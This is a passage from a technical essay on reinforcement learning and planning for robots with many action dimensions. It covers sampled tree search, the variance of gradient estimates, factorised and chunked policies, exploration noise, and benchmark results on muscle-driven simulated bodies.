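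The sampling needs a correction because the policy already draws likely actions more often, and using its probabilities again in the formula above would count them twice. Hubert and colleagues divide each action's probability in the search by its probability of being drawn. If the samples come straight from the policy, the two probabilities cancel and every draw gets equal weight.

Sampled MuZero learned to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, even from camera images alone. On another humanoid with 56 action dimensions, it beat earlier published results using less than a tenth of the experience. It could learn high-dimensional tasks with as few as five sampled actions per state. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) still describes this sampling method as the popular approach for continuous actions.

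*Progressive widening* adds actions during the search instead of fixing their number in advance. A position that the search has visited $N$ times may have up to about $kN^{\alpha}$ actions. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 10 actions after 100 visits and 100 actions after 10,000. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) used progressive widening to extend MuZero to continuous actions and beat soft actor-critic, but only on tasks with one or two action dimensions. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) combines progressive widening with actions drawn from a learned policy to plan how a robot should rearrange objects.

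More action dimensions don't always make search harder. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a search method that assumes deterministic dynamics did 2.8 times better than a standard tree search on a noisy humanoid with 17 action dimensions, but 12.7 times worse on a hopper with three. The paper attributes the poor hopper result to randomness.

Chaubard and Gupta correctly say that a robot can't search every action, but they are wrong that this rules out AlphaGo's kind of planning. The planner needs a policy that can suggest at least one good action.

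### The cost of each extra joint

A continuous policy for 16 joints outputs 16 means and usually 16 standard deviations. The robot draws one action from these distributions and learns from the result, without comparing that action with the other $10^{16}$. The noise changes all 16 joints at once, which makes it hard to work out which changes helped.

A simple case shows how much this costs. Suppose that the robot takes a single action $a$ and gets a reward of $g^{\top}a$, where $g$ contains one slope for each of $n$ dimensions. The action is $a = \theta + w$, where $\theta$ holds the means and $w$ is independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With the noise-free reward as the baseline, as in the experiments by Suh and colleagues, one zeroth-order sample of the gradient is

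$$\hat g = \frac{(g^{\top}w)\,w}{\sigma^2}$$

Its average is $g$, the true gradient. To find its variance, turn the axes so that $g$ points along the first one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[w_1^2\left(w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2\right)\right] = \|g\|^2\,(3 + n - 1)$$

because $w_1^4$ averages $3\sigma^4$ and each of the other $n-1$ products averages $\sigma^4$. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient leaves a variance of $(n+1)\|g\|^2$. The average of $N$ samples therefore has a relative error of

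$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{N}}$$

| Action dimensions | Example | Samples for a 10% error | Actions in a grid with 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steering and acceleration | 300 | 100 |
| 29 | Unitree G1 humanoid | 3,000 | $10^{29}$ |
| 152 | Simulated legs with 152 muscles | 15,300 | $10^{152}$ |

In two dimensions, trying every point on the grid takes less computation than sampling. In the G1's 29 dimensions, trying every point would be impossible, but a parallel simulator can produce 3,000 samples in very little time. Training can also use rougher gradient estimates. With 30 samples for the G1, the error is as large as the gradient, but the update still typically points within roughly 45 degrees of the right direction.

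Every first-order sample equals $g$ exactly, so one sample is enough. The derivatives of the dynamics are therefore more useful on bodies with more joints, even though learning is possible without them. A learned reward function can also help. The reward here is linear and noise-free, so 30 trials would be enough to solve for its 29 slopes and a constant. A quadratic reward would require 465 trials.

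### Avoiding the list

Q-learning, an older model-free method, does have a problem with large action spaces. It learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and picks the action with the highest value. With continuous actions, finding that maximum means solving an optimisation problem at every step, which Lillicrap and colleagues considered too slow to be practical. The actor in DDPG and soft actor-critic makes this search unnecessary. One backward pass through the critic gives the slope of $Q$ for every joint, so the calculation takes little compute even with many joints, although the critic needs enough varied data to get those slopes right.

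A policy can also choose a level for each joint separately, without listing every combination of levels. With 10 levels and 16 joints, the network outputs 160 probabilities. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand used 11 levels for each of its 20 joints, so its policy needed 220 probabilities to cover about $7 \times 10^{20}$ combinations. Hubert and colleagues used the same kind of policy for their humanoids.

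Choosing each part of an action separately can produce parts that clash. Suppose two fingers can turn an object by both moving left or both moving right. A policy that independently gives each finger a 50% chance of either direction will send them opposite ways half the time. Some vision-language-action models avoid this by generating an action as a series of *tokens*, as a language model generates words, so each choice can depend on the previous ones. An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers, each with 256 possible levels. That gives about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible actions, more than the talk's robot has, but the model chooses among only 256 levels at a time.

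Many robot policies also output a *chunk* of several future actions at once. Physical Intelligence's $\pi_0$ predicts 50. If a task takes 500 commands and the robot carries out each chunk in full, the policy makes only 10 decisions. Each decision has 50 times as many dimensions, yet learning often becomes easier because the movements are consistent and there are fewer decisions to link to the final result. But the robot reacts late if an object slips in the middle of a chunk.

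Driving systems can use much shorter lists of options than the talk suggests. The planner PDM-Closed compares 15 candidate paths, combining five speeds with three positions across the lane, but it can't choose any other manoeuvre. Gigaflow's policy picks from 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It can still reach a wide range of speeds and steering angles because it makes a new choice every 0.3 seconds.

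### Why time and exploration matter more

The relative error formula also applies to a plan that sets every action in advance, if the return is linear in all of them. A plan with $H$ steps has $nH$ dimensions. For a car with two controls that makes ten decisions a second, a 100-second plan has 2,000 dimensions, so a 10% error takes 200,100 rollouts. A single action with 152 dimensions needs only 15,300. Holding each of the car's actions for one second reduces its rollouts to 20,100. A policy that reacts to the state is more complicated, but Suh and colleagues' bound on its variance also grows with $nH$.

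Sparse rewards can make learning hopeless even in the smallest action space. Suppose a machine has two buttons and gives a reward only after 40 correct presses in a row. Random pressing succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A humanoid that gets some reward for every small improvement is much easier to train, even with hundreds of action dimensions.

Extra actuators can also weaken exploration. Suppose one muscle drives a joint, and random noise changes its torque with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. Lifting the foot takes an extra 1 unit of torque, which the noise produces in about 2.3% of trials. If four muscles share the work, each with its own noise, their random changes partly cancel and the foot lifts only about once in 32,000 trials. With 100 muscles, it practically never lifts. If all 100 muscles received the same noise, the foot would again lift in about 2.3% of trials.

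*Diff-Muscle* (2026) identifies this cancellation as a weakness of standard reinforcement learning on muscle-driven bodies. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (Wei, Zuo and Sui, 2026) proves a similar result for an arm of fixed length divided into $n$ links. With independent noise of a fixed size at each joint, the variance of the hand's position shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

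Noise also cancels over time, so a robot that draws new noise 50 times a second mostly trembles on the spot. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore used noise that changes gradually, which pushes a limb the same way for several steps. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) attributes inefficient exploration partly to policies that have to command every muscle hundreds of times a second. Its policy sets a threshold length for each muscle, and a simulated stretch reflex computes the activation, so the policy can make decisions less often.

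Delays, noise and missing sensor readings can reduce performance more than a large number of action dimensions does. Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero on a benchmark that adds such problems at three levels of difficulty. On the humanoid, its score fell from 289 at the easiest level to 109 at the middle level and 1.2 at the hardest, while the number of action dimensions stayed the same.

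### Bodies with up to 700 muscles

Georgiev and colleagues compared five methods on simulated bodies of different sizes. The scores below are final rewards divided by PPO's.

| Body | Action dimensions | PPO | Soft actor-critic | TD-MPC2 | SHAC | PWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Muscle-driven legs | 152 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 1.08 |

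PPO and soft actor-critic, both model-free, did far better at 152 dimensions than TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. SHAC, which uses the simulator's derivatives, had its largest advantage over PPO at that size, as the formula would suggest. PWM, which takes its gradients from a learned model, beat PPO by less than the usual variation between runs, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that PWM doesn't scale well to this body. PPO trained with 1,024 simulated copies and the other methods with 64, so the table compares final performance, not the amount of data used.

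*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four model-free methods on a full simulated body with 416 muscles. The table gives average success rates for three of the methods on six balancing and posture tasks and six movement tasks, such as walking, jumping and crawling.

| Method | How it explores | Balance and posture | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Independent noise for each muscle | 42% | 0% |
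| DepRL | Adds a signal that excites stretched muscles and relaxes shortened ones | 50% | 41% |
| DynSyn with soft actor-critic | Groups muscles that act together | 57% | 81% |

The fourth method, PPO, failed every balance and posture task, so a standard model-free algorithm can fail on a body this complex. But all the methods controlled the same 416 muscles, and grouping the muscles raised soft actor-critic's success at movement from 0% to 81%. The problem was mainly how the algorithm explored, and a model-free method solved it.

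Grouping muscles rules out movements that need them to act separately. Wei and colleagues keep every muscle independent and use the critic to guide exploration. Their method draws an action from an ordinary noisy policy, then moves it a few steps in the direction the critic predicts will raise the return. A second network learns to make these adjustments, and the body tries the adjusted actions. This model-free method learned agile movements on a simulated body with 700 muscles.

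*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) added the same kind of exploration to training with many parallel simulations. According to the paper, independent noise often makes opposing muscles tighten at the same time, which stiffens the body. Pushing each action towards a higher predicted return helps the policy find coordinated movements.
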